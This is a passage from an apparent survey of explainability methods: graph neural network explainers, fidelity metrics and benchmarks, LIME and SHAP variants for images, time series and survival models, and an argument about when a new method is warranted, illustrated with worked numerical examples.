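A is the table of edges, M holds one adjustable number per edge, σ converts each number to a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A penalty on the sum of the weights keeps the explanation small. Another penalty, on the entropy of each weight, pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 because entropy is highest at 0.5. At the end, the program drops the edges with low weights.

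Both penalties matter even for account A, which has a single neighbour, B. Suppose a bank approves accounts with probability 1/(1 + e^−(f − 4)), where f is the one-layer value. With an edge weight of w, f is 3 + 2w, so the probability is 0.73 with the edge and 0.27 without it. If the size penalty is w, the total loss is 1.31 at both w = 0 and w = 1 but only 1.19 at w = 0.5, so the best mask contains half an edge. An entropy penalty with a coefficient of 0.5, computed with natural logarithms, raises the loss at w = 0.5 to 1.54, which is now the highest value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent therefore moves the weight towards 0 or 1. If the search starts at w = 0.5, it keeps the edge when the size penalty is slightly smaller and drops it when the penalty is slightly larger. The explanation thus depends on the penalty settings as well as on the network.

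GNNExplainer learns a second mask for node features. It replaces masked features with values drawn from the data, as in marginal removal, because setting them to zero would hide the importance of features whose values are already close to zero.

Ying and colleagues justify the soft mask with an inequality that requires the network to be a convex function. They acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, so they rely on their finding that the procedure often produced good explanations. On artificial graphs with planted patterns, they report accuracy up to 43.0 percent higher than the alternatives achieved. On real molecules, the method picked out nitro groups, which chemists associate with mutations.

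### Other graph explainers

GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every prediction, which is slow on a large dataset. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposed PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to produce masks for many graphs. For each edge, this network takes the GNN's final representations of the two end nodes and outputs a number that determines the probability of keeping the edge. To explain a node's label, the network also takes that node's representation, because an edge can matter for one node's label but not another's.

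During training, PGExplainer samples subgraphs from these probabilities and compares the GNN's predictions on them with its original prediction. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the loss as this comparison plus a penalty that keeps the subgraph sparse. The trained explainer can explain new graphs without further fitting. It explains only edges, not node features, and it samples each edge independently, so it cannot directly represent two edges mattering only together.

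SubgraphX searches for a subgraph instead of scoring edges separately. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) describes the method, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, as many game-playing programs do to explore promising moves. Each step of the search prunes nodes from the current subgraph. SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its approximate Shapley value, treating the subgraph as one player in a game and the nodes within reach of message passing as the other players. This score accounts for interactions inside the subgraph, but the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the search tree grows exponentially with the size of the graph, which rules out large graphs.

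PGM-Explainer is closer to LIME. According to the same survey, it perturbs the graph many times, records the predictions, discards unimportant variables and fits a Bayesian network to the rest. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend on which, so the explanation can show that two nodes matter jointly, but fitting it takes a lot of computation. GraphLIME, another surrogate method, selects the node features that best account for predictions in a node's neighbourhood, but it doesn't return edges. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) also describes DnX, which trains a simpler GNN to imitate the original and then explains that simpler model.

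Counterfactual methods such as CF-GNNExplainer look for the smallest change to the edges that alters the prediction. If a stricter bank approves only accounts with a value of at least 4, deleting the edge between A and B is enough to change A's approval to a refusal.

XGNN explains a whole class instead of one prediction by generating a small graph that the network strongly associates with the class. Luo and colleagues point out that this graph may not be part of any real input. The graph can suggest what the network responds to, but it doesn't explain a particular molecule's label.

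### In what sense GNNExplainer is model-agnostic

Ying and colleagues call GNNExplainer "model-agnostic" because it works for any GNN that they can describe by message, aggregation and update functions, and for node, edge and graph predictions alike. But it needs more access than queries:

| Method | What it returns | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Weights for edges and features | Gradients, and a network that accepts fractional edges |
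| PGExplainer | A probability for each edge | Gradients and the network's node representations |
| SubgraphX | One subgraph | Outputs for altered graphs |
| PGM-Explainer | A diagram of dependent nodes | Outputs for altered graphs |
| GraphLIME | Important node features | Outputs and features of nearby nodes |
| Counterfactual edge deletion | A few edges to delete | Outputs, though gradients speed up the search |
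| XGNN | A typical graph for a class | Outputs for generated graphs |

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) says that GNNExplainer has no access to the internal model and relies on random perturbations. This is hard to reconcile with the original GNNExplainer paper, which fits the mask by gradient descent through the network. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) says that GNNExplainer requires full differentiability and PGExplainer requires message passing, and describes a graph network that meets neither requirement.

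GNNExplainer therefore works with any differentiable GNN, much as Integrated Gradients works with any differentiable model. It also shares the weakness of Integrated Gradients when inputs can take only two values. For example, networks that compute 3 + 2w and 3 + 2w² for account A agree whether the edge is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0), but they can get different masks because they differ at intermediate values such as w = 0.5.

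### Two fidelity scores

Without a correct explanation to compare with, researchers usually test a subgraph by running the network with and without it. Suppose a network gives a molecule's predicted class a probability of 0.9. The probability is 0.3 after the analyst deletes the explanation, and 0.85 when the network sees only the explanation. The two fidelity scores are:

fidelity+ = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and fidelity− = 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05.

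A high fidelity+ indicates that the explanation was necessary for the prediction, and a low fidelity− indicates that it is sufficient. The terms are not used consistently. Proszewska and Siddharth, for example, give "sufficiency" as another name for fidelity+.

Neither score is enough alone. An explanation that contains the whole graph has a perfect fidelity− of 0, so researchers usually report the size of the explanation as well. Redundant evidence can give a good explanation a poor fidelity+. If a network detects chlorine and a molecule has two chlorine atoms, an explanation that highlights one of them has a fidelity+ of 0, because the other atom keeps the prediction unchanged. Its fidelity− is also close to 0, which is correct, since one atom is enough to produce the prediction.

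The scores also assume that the network's response to a fragment reflects the information in that fragment. In the example, deleting any random part of the same size might lower the probability to 0.5 because the remainder no longer looks like a molecule. Then only 0.2 of the fidelity+ of 0.6 would be specific to the explanation. Fidelity− can be too high or too low, since a network might also give a tiny fragment a high probability for reasons unrelated to the original prediction.

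Proszewska and Siddharth try to reduce this problem by testing larger subgraphs. To test sufficiency, they keep the explanation, keep each other node with a probability of one half, and check whether the predicted class stays the same. To test necessity, they delete the explanation and again keep each other node with a probability of one half. The necessity test removes more of the graph than fidelity+ does, so a change of class may have little to do with the explanation.

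### Masks that change the network's behaviour

Soft masks cause a related problem while the explainer is still searching. Networks usually learn from graphs whose edges are either present or absent, but GNNExplainer and PGExplainer evaluate them on graphs with fractional edges. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this on BA-2motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain either a house-shaped pattern or a ring. A network trained on ordinary edges classified one graph correctly, but misclassified it when they set the pattern's edges to 0.9 and all the others to 0.3, as a good explanation might.

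Their solution, STORE, trains a second network on both ordinary and weighted graphs. It starts with a large explanation and gives the edges inside it higher random weights than those outside. It then retrains the network on these graphs and repeats with smaller explanations, for up to about three rounds. The final explanation therefore describes the second network. Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each graph has a unique explanation that doesn't change when the graph grows. The molecule with two chlorine atoms violates the uniqueness assumption, because either atom is enough to explain the prediction.

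In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that multiplying messages by a mask is itself part of the problem. When they kept the edges in the correct explanations and masked the others, the network's internal representations still moved away from the originals. Masking shrinks messages, so each node receives a weaker total signal whether or not the masked edges carried useful information. They call this effect scale drift. For example, if a mask keeps three of ten equally large messages at full strength and reduces the other seven to a tenth, the average squared size of all ten falls to 31 percent of the original.

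Their theorem gives this contraction for each layer. Their corollary that the drift grows with depth relies on adding up one lower bound per layer, and that total would grow even if later layers were affected no more than earlier ones. Their measurements are better evidence that the drift accumulates, because the gap persisted or widened from layer to layer in two kinds of GNN.

NICE replaces part of each message m with noise instead of shrinking it:

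√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε,

where ε is a random vector of the same length as m, and ρ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the original message. The average squared length stays the same for every ρ. The program looks for the smallest amount of restoration that keeps the prediction stable under different random draws. It then scores each edge by integrating gradients along the path from pure noise to that point. All this requires changing messages inside the network, although Luo and colleagues class similar methods, including GNNExplainer, as black-box explainers.

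On eight molecular tasks with known explanations, NICE ranked relevant edges above irrelevant ones with an average AUC of 84.0 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the next best method. Guessing would give about 50. A separate comparison is less reassuring. Luo and colleagues kept either the correct edges or random ones, corrupted the rest, and measured how far the prediction deteriorated:

| Task and edges kept | Masking | Noise |
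|---|---|---|
| Counting rings, correct edges | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Counting rings, random edges | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Finding large rings, correct edges | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Finding large rings, random edges | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Noise disturbs the prediction much less, which Luo and colleagues count as an improvement. But an explainer relies on the prediction getting worse when the wrong edges are kept instead of the correct ones, and with noise, correct and random edges give almost the same result. One possible reason is that a noisy message still indicates that an edge exists, which may be much of the information a network uses to recognise rings. NICE's high AUC shows that its full procedure can still find relevant edges, but these averages make it harder to attribute that success to the noise alone.

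### Planted explanations

Researchers often build graphs with a known pattern, train a network to detect it and check whether an explainer finds it. This gives a clear score but assumes that the network uses the whole pattern. In BA-2motifs, the network has to tell graphs containing a house, which is a square with a triangular roof, from graphs containing a ring. It could do this by the triangle alone, and an explainer that correctly highlighted only the triangle would then score lower for missing the rest of the house. The network could also recognise rings by the absence of a triangle, and then no part of the ring would be the correct explanation. Nerini and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should be judged against the model's behaviour, not against a pattern chosen by people.

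MUTAG, a small real dataset of molecules tested in the laboratory for whether they cause mutations, is a popular test of graph explainers. Researchers usually treat nitro groups as the correct explanation, but Proszewska and colleagues point out that the laboratory results may depend on subtler factors, so nobody can be certain which atoms are responsible.

Their own benchmark, B-XAIC, combines real molecules with labels that follow exact rules. They sampled 50,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database and defined seven tasks. Five are to detect one feature each: boron, phosphorus, any halogen, indole (a structure of two joined rings), or any of the 480 PAINS patterns, which often cause false positives in drug screening. The other two are to tell whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

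The benchmark also tests molecules in which the pattern is absent. A molecule without boron has no atom that makes it boron-free, so Proszewska and colleagues expect an explainer to treat all atoms alike. The explainer gets 1 point if no atom's score is a statistical outlier and 0 otherwise. For molecules with the pattern, they measure AUROC, the chance that a relevant atom scores higher than an irrelevant one. The results below are averages over the seven tasks for GIN, the most accurate network they tested. The last row shows the results for a useless method that gives every atom the same score.

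| Method | Pattern absent | Pattern present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, based on gradients | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Equal scores for every atom | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Gradient methods were good at finding a pattern but often highlighted atoms in molecules that had none. The useless method has a higher average than GNNExplainer, which is a good reason to read the two columns separately, as Proszewska and colleagues advise. PGExplainer, which scores only edges, ranked relevant bonds best (0.72) but produced outliers in 98 percent of the molecules without a pattern.

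These scores are informative only if the network learned the rules. To check this, Proszewska and colleagues replaced the relevant atoms with carbon. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron and from 94.0 to 39.6 for PAINS. This is strong evidence that the network learned the boron rule and weaker evidence that it learned the PAINS rule. For large rings, they report a weighted F1 of 93.0, but only 5.7 percent of the molecules have such a ring, so always answering "no" would score about 91.6. A poor explanation score on that task may therefore mean that the network didn't learn the rule, not that the explanation method failed.

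### Comparing networks and explainers

Proszewska and Siddharth's framework, AIM, uses ten measures to compare explanations across networks as well as explainers. Two check explanations against known answers. Five assess explanations of single predictions for sufficiency, necessity, stability when node features change, stability when edges change, and consistency between repeated runs. The other three concern patterns that some networks are designed to learn, such as small graphs that they compare with each node's surroundings. These measures check whether changing the patterns changes the explanations of single predictions, and whether the patterns duplicate each other.

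For GIN on BA-2motifs, the overlap between the highlighted nodes and the planted pattern was 0.50 with Integrated Gradients and 0.25 with GNNExplainer. Each graph has 25 nodes, five of them in the pattern, so highlighting the whole graph would score 0.20. The reported overlaps use the highlighting cut-off that gave the highest overlap, which inflates every method's score.

Networks designed to be interpretable did no better. Their best overlaps on the same data ranged from 0.26 to 0.49, and changing their learned patterns often had little effect on their explanations of single predictions. Proszewska and Siddharth used these results to redesign one of the networks as XGKN, which raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.50 and connected the learned patterns more closely to the explanations of single predictions.

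Nerini and colleagues evaluated explainers without using known correct explanations. They generated about two million explanations with eight explainers on ten tasks, which covered classification and regression for both nodes and edges. To measure pertinence, they deleted edges or replaced features, both in the explainer's order of importance and in a random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the output more, so guessing should score about 0.5. They also counted how many changes it took to alter the prediction, up to a limit of 100, and measured running time and whether repeated runs gave the same explanation.

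These are some of their results for edge classification:

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Edge deletions needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.87 | 0.83 | 50.9 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 48.7 | 0.73 |
| Deconvolution | 0.56 | 0.81 | 50.7 | 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.76 | 0.54 | 63.3 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.31 | 0.31 | 82.9 | 12.43 |

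No explainer was best on every measure and task, but Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, came close. Nerini and colleagues recommend it for most purposes because Integrated Gradients is only slightly better and much slower. GNNExplainer was much better at ranking features than edges, even though it was designed to find subgraphs. The pertinence measure counts ties as failures, so an explainer can score below 0.5 without being worse than guessing.

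Nerini and colleagues didn't test whether explainers highlight parts of a graph when nothing in it is relevant, so the recommendation doesn't conflict with B-XAIC, where Input×Gradient scored 0.83 with the pattern present but only 0.54 with it absent. They also excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GraphLIME, each of which lacked an open-source licence, couldn't handle every task, or couldn't score both features and edges. Their software is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily repeat the comparison. They advise users to check pertinence and the number of changes needed on 50 to 100 cases from their own data, and on at least 200 before relying on an explainer in production.

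## How application-specific methods multiply

Graph explainers are one of many families of methods adapted to a particular kind of data or task. *Which LIME should I trust?* lists 48 offshoots of LIME alone. Most of these adaptations keep the basic procedure of altering inputs, querying the model and summarising the outputs, but change the unit that gets a score, the way of removing it, the explanation target or the form of display. For example, audioLIME separates a recording into sources such as vocals, piano and drums, scores those, and lets the user listen to the explanation.

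### Images and time series

For images, LIME groups neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels and removes a patch by replacing it with a neutral value such as the average brightness. DSEG-LIME draws the patches with a segmentation model called Segment Anything, so that they look more meaningful to people. To remove a patch, SLICE blurs it by an amount that adapts to the image.

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *DD-CAM* that the choice of patches and filler can substantially affect the results of LIME and SHAP, so they remove parts of the network's computation instead. A vision model turns an image into internal units, such as maps of where a visual pattern occurs. Their method sets groups of units to zero as long as the predicted class stays the same, stops when no single remaining unit can be removed, and draws a heatmap from what is left. This avoids unnatural patches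 in the image, but most of a network's units are rarely zero at once, so layers inside the network may now receive off-distribution inputs instead.

For networks whose units add separately to the class scores, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once and claim that the result is still minimal, but it may not be. Suppose three units contribute 3, 2 and −4 to the predicted class's lead over its rival, so the lead is 1. Testing them in that order keeps the first two, because removing either would reverse the prediction, and drops the third. The lead is now 5, so the unit that contributes 2 could also be removed without changing the prediction.

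On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's heatmaps overlapped with the regions marked by radiologists 45 percent better than the best competing method's heatmaps did. All the competing methods also use the network's internals, so this result doesn't show whether DD-CAM beats LIME or SHAP. Agreement with radiologists measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

In a time series, such as a heart recording, the usual unit is a window of consecutive readings. Suppose the readings are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and the analyst removes the middle two:

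| Replacement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 10, 11, 0, 0, 14, 15 |
| The average of the series | 10, 11, 12.5, 12.5, 14, 15 |
| A straight line between the neighbours | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |

Replacing readings with zeros creates a sudden drop, and a model that detects sudden drops will react to the replacement. The straight line reproduces the original readings, so the window scores 0 whatever the model does. The order of the readings also matters, because shuffling a heartbeat recording keeps its values but removes its rhythm.

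Methods for time series differ mainly in these choices. TS-MULE changes how LIME divides the series into windows. Sig-LIME adds random noise to the windows and fits a random forest instead of a linear surrogate. LIMESegment found that the replacement values strongly affect LIME's performance, so it also generates realistic ones.

### When the output is a curve

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event, such as a patient's relapse. Many records are censored, which usually means that observation ended before the event happened. A survival model typically returns a curve instead of a single number. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among people who have not yet had it. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t, and S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

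An analyst could choose one time, such as five years, and explain S(5) with ordinary LIME, but would miss a feature that matters only later. Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, use the whole curve. They replace LIME's linear surrogate with a Cox model, the standard regression for survival data:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(b₁·x₁ + … + b_d·x_d).

The baseline hazard h₀ depends only on time, and the features multiply it by the same amount at every time. A coefficient of 0.69, for example, means that one more unit of the feature always doubles the hazard. SurvLIME generates points x_k near the patient, queries the model for the cumulative hazard of each, and chooses the coefficients b that minimise

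Σ_k w_k Σ_j v_kj² · [ln H_j(x_k) − ln H₀_j − b·x_k]² · (t_{j+1} − t_j).

Here w_k gives nearby points more weight, and j runs over the intervals between observed events. Comparing logarithms makes the best coefficients easy to find, and the factor v = H/ln H is meant to correct for not comparing the curves themselves. As published, the factor is undefined when H is 1 (survival has fallen to 37 percent), because ln H is then 0. It also gives an interval with H = 0.99 more than 18,000 times the weight of an equally long one with H = 0.5.

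Kovalev and colleagues tested SurvLIME on a Cox model trained on a mixture of two populations with different true coefficients. SurvLIME's coefficients closely matched those of the trained model rather than those of either population, which is correct because SurvLIME is meant to explain the model. But SurvLIME returns one number per feature, so it can't describe a treatment that helps at first and harms later.

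*SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each feature a curve over time. A feature's score at time t, φ_t, is its Shapley value for the survival probability S(t), so the features' scores at time t add up to the difference between the patient's S(t) and the average S(t).

The toy model can show how this works. Let the yearly hazard of relapse be f/10, so that S(t) = exp(−f·t/10). The hazard is 0.5 for patients with both risk factors and 0.3 for patients with only x1, and patients without x1 never relapse. If the four inputs are equally likely, the results for a patient with both factors are:

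| Years | Average survival | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Patient's survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 | −0.180 | −0.050 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.729 | −0.293 | −0.068 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.576 | −0.441 | −0.053 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.514 | −0.491 | −0.016 | 0.007 |

For patients with x1, x2 adds 0.2 to the hazard in every year. Its score for survival is largest after about two and a half years and then fades, because nearly all patients with x1 eventually relapse, with or without x2. If we explain the hazard instead, the scores are 0.225 for x1 and 0.075 for x2 at all times. A survival score that changes over time is therefore not evidence that the feature's effect on the hazard changes.

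The choice of target can also create interactions. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) points out that features can have separate effects on the log-hazard but interact when the same model is expressed as a hazard or a survival probability. For example, suppose the yearly hazard is 0.1 and each of two features doubles it at all times. The features don't interact on the log-hazard scale, but their joint effect on the survival probability is 0.06 lower than the sum of their separate effects after one year and 0.12 higher after ten.

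Krzyziński and colleagues also reduce each curve to a single importance score, the area between the curve and zero. In the example, x1 is 3.8 times as important as x2 over two years and 8.7 times as important over ten. They measure the area up to the last observed event, so a longer study can change the features' relative importance even if the model stays the same.

They tested the curves on simulated data in which one feature lowers the hazard at first and raises it later. For a random survival forest, a version of the random forest that predicts survival curves, the feature's score was positive for more than 5 percent of the period and negative for more than 5 percent in 95 percent of the records. This never happened for a Cox model, which can't represent such a change. But it also happened in 48 percent of the forest's explanations for a feature that was pure noise. This is presumably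 because scores near zero easily change sign, so a change of sign means little unless the curve moves well away from zero.

Another test used Cox models whose coefficients gave a known ranking of the features. SurvSHAP(t) had an average rank correlation with that ranking of 0.92 on one dataset and 0.75 on another, compared with 0.76 and 0.45 for SurvLIME. Three of the five features in each dataset had almost no influence, so the correlations partly reflect how the methods ordered those three.

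### Variants of the survival methods

*SurvLIME-Inf* (2020) appeared two months after SurvLIME and compares two curves by the largest gap between them. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025) introduce GradSHAP(t) in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*. It also gives each feature a curve but uses gradients, so it works only on neural networks. They report that it balances speed and accuracy better than SurvSHAP(t) or SurvLIME.

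*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains predictions for patients who are measured repeatedly. It scores each pair of a feature and a time, so blood pressure in March and blood pressure in June count separately. Ten features measured at 12 visits become 120 units, and the number of subsets rises from about a thousand to 2^120. The units are also strongly dependent, because a patient's blood pressure in June resembles the reading in March. Temporal DynSHAP, a variant, therefore learns linear relations over time and uses them for conditional removal. On synthetic data with known attributions, it recovered time-dependent features more accurately than marginal removal did. It would presumably help less with features that depend non-linearly on their past values.

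### Anomalies and clusters

Anomaly detection looks for records unlike the rest, such as fraudulent payments, often without labelled examples. Without labels, analysts can't compute permutation importance from the model's error, so they usually explain the anomaly score instead. Removing a feature by replacing its value can create an unusual record, which the detector is built to flag. Suppose the normal records are (0,0) and (1,1), and a record's anomaly score is its squared distance from the nearest normal record. The record (1,1) scores 0. Replacing its x2 with the value from a random normal record gives (1,0) half the time, which scores 1. "Removing" x2 therefore raises the average score to 0.5, even though the original record was normal.

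Clustering sorts records into groups without labels. The k-means algorithm assigns each record to the nearest of k centres, and its output is a group number, which can't sensibly be averaged. An analyst can instead explain how much closer the record is to its own centre than to the next one. Suppose a record lies at (2,1), its own centre at (3,1) and the other centre at (0,0). The squared distances are 1 and 5, so the gap is 4. Squared distances add up over the features, so 3 of the gap comes from the first feature and 1 from the second. The analyst needs to know the centres to calculate this, but doesn't need to remove any features.

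### Architecture, data or question

People call a method "specialised" when it suits one model architecture, one type of data or one kind of question, and these three meanings are easily confused. SurvSHAP(t) is specialised to survival curves but works on any model that returns one. DD-CAM is specialised to the architecture of vision models. GradSHAP(t) is specialised in both ways, because it works only on neural networks that predict survival.

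*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents explanations specialised to the architecture of two kinds of classifier. Nearest-neighbour classifiers assign the most common class among the closest training examples, and support vector machines classify a record by its weighted similarity to selected training examples. Earlier researchers had rewritten anomaly detectors and k-means models as neural networks in order to explain them with layer-wise relevance propagation, and Bley and colleagues do the same for these classifiers.

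With a single neighbour, the rewritten network calculates the same quantity as in the clustering example. If the nearest example of the predicted class is at (3,1) and the nearest of the other class is at (0,0), the record at (2,1) gets an output of 4, which can be split into scores of 3 and 1. Bley and colleagues adjust the split with a setting η between 0 and 1, where η = 1 gives these scores. Intermediate values were more accurate in their tests, but with η = 0.5 the scores are 7.5 and 1.5, which add up to 9 instead of 4.

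The explanation takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice, whereas SHAP needs many runs. Bley and colleagues also report that their method was more accurate than common model-agnostic methods on a broad range of datasets. But the rewritten network only has to match the original's class, not the strength of its vote, so the method changes what is explained as well as how the explanation is computed.

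Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, start from the user's question instead. Engineers often train a fast model, called a surrogate, to imitate a slow simulation, such as one of the air flowing around a wing. This kind of surrogate is built for speed and may itself be a black box. Palar and colleagues survey how existing explanation methods can help at each stage of design. Engineers can use global methods to identify the variables that matter and check that the trends make physical sense, then use local methods to examine a particular failure or a promising design.

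Data problems such as correlated inputs, mixtures of numerical and categorical variables, and systems that change over time still cause difficulties. But the engineers' questions don't by themselves require new algorithms. Engineers can also check a surprising result by running the original simulation at a few points, which most users of explanations can't do.

### How many methods there are

The number of possible methods multiplies with each choice in their design. Five ways to remove features and five ways to summarise their influence give 25 combinations for each explanation target. Covert and colleagues combined such choices into 80 methods, 68 of them new, and tested them on three datasets.

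Many of the 80 gave similar results. On census data, drawing each replacement value separately gave nearly the same explanations as drawing them all from one record, probably because the features were not strongly dependent or the model ignored the dependence. Shapley values were also close to Banzhaf values, which weight the subsets of features differently.

*Which LIME should I trust?* divides LIME into four steps: creating the features, generating the samples, fitting the surrogate and presenting the result. About three quarters of the 48 variants change only one or two steps. Kovalev and colleagues designed SurvLIME for outputs that are curves, but the survey lists it as a remedy for LIME's slowness, perhaps because the explanation target is not one of the four steps.

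Sorting the variants by the data they were designed for is more revealing:

| Designed for | Variants |
|---|---|
| Tables, excluding survival data | 19 |
| Text, tables and images alike | 9 |
| Images | 6 |
| Time series | 6 |
| Text | 2 |
| Audio | 2 |
| Survival data | 2 |
| Graphs | 1 |
| Images with text | 1 |

The original LIME already worked on text, tables and images, so only 12 of the 48 variants extend it to new kinds of data or output. The other 36 are meant to improve it where it could already be used.

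There are now so many methods that some have nearly identical names. S-LIME and s-LIME are different methods, as are G-LIME, GLIME and gLIME. The survey at one point cites the GLIME paper for the method used by gLIME. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) has to distinguish SurvSHAP(t) from SurvSHAP, which uses ordinary SHAP values to find groups of patients with similar predicted survival.

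### Is the specialisation necessary?

The main argument for specialised methods is that there is no neutral way to remove a feature. A replacement value that works for a column of incomes can make a heart recording look abnormal. Existing methods may also be unable to represent the answer. For example, a single SurvLIME coefficient can't describe an effect that changes direction.

The evidence that no method is best everywhere, which supporters can also cite, is weaker than it looks. Covert and colleagues ran deletion tests on images of handwritten digits, varying how the tests removed pixels and scoring each method by how much the model's loss rose. Both methods below use Shapley values, but one replaces missing pixels with zeros and the other uses a second model trained to imitate the original when some pixels are hidden. Higher scores are better.

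| Removal used in the test | Method using zeros | Method using a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 3.2 |

As expected of deletion tests, each method scores best when the test removes features the way that method does. The reversal shows that the right choice of method depends on what removal should mean, not that either method is better suited to images of digits. If the right form of removal depends on the data, the analyst may only need to change a setting in existing software.

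Critics of the proliferation can point to weak comparisons. *Which LIME should I trust?* found that about half the variants had no public code. Many papers compare their variant only with standard LIME, whose faults are well known, so they can't show that it improves on other fixes for the same fault. Papers that include another variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because their code is available. SurvLIME had no public implementation until Krzyziński and colleagues wrote one two years later to compare it with their own method. *SurvLIMEpy* (2023) has since added another.

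Tests with users are also inconsistent. In 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?* suggested comparing different kinds of explanation in tests with real users. Nine years later, the survey still found no standard procedure for such tests. In some studies people work with the explanations, while in others they only pick the one they prefer, and sample sizes vary.

The best reply to the critics is that a small change can matter a great deal. In the time-series example, replacing two readings with a straight line instead of zeros determines whether the window can have any score. And if a paper claims only to make LIME more stable, repeated runs can support that claim without a user study. These are good reasons to study small changes, but they don't justify comparing a new method with the weakest available alternative. Nor does each change need its own name and software. The largest-gap distance in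 SurvLIME-Inf, for example, could be an option in SurvLIME.

### When a new method is warranted

A new method is warranted if existing ones give a wrong answer, or can't express the right one, in a case where the answer is known. Its designers should first try to fix the problem by changing the settings of an existing method, such as the grouping of features, the background data or the explanation target. They should then compare the new method with the best existing variant, using at least one test that doesn't remove features the way the new method does. If they claim the new method helps people, they should also test it on people doing a task with a known answer.

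SurvSHAP(t) meets the first condition if the existing method is SurvLIME, since no set of Cox coefficients can describe an effect that changes from harmful to helpful over time. It does less well if the existing method is ordinary SHAP, because an analyst could get the same curves by applying SHAP to S(1), S(2) and so on, and joining up the scores. This would take no more queries, since each query already returns the whole survival curve. Krzyziński and colleagues mainly added a better choice of target and display, along with software that makes the method convenient to use.

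Bley and colleagues have a stronger case for a new algorithm, because no choice of settings would let SHAP explain a nearest-neighbour classifier in two runs. That saving matters much more when explaining a million predictions than when explaining ten. For repeated medical measurements, a fair comparison for Temporal DynSHAP would be ordinary SHAP with each patient's readings grouped by feature. Grouping avoids mixing one patient's March reading with another's June reading, but it can't show which reading within a group mattered.
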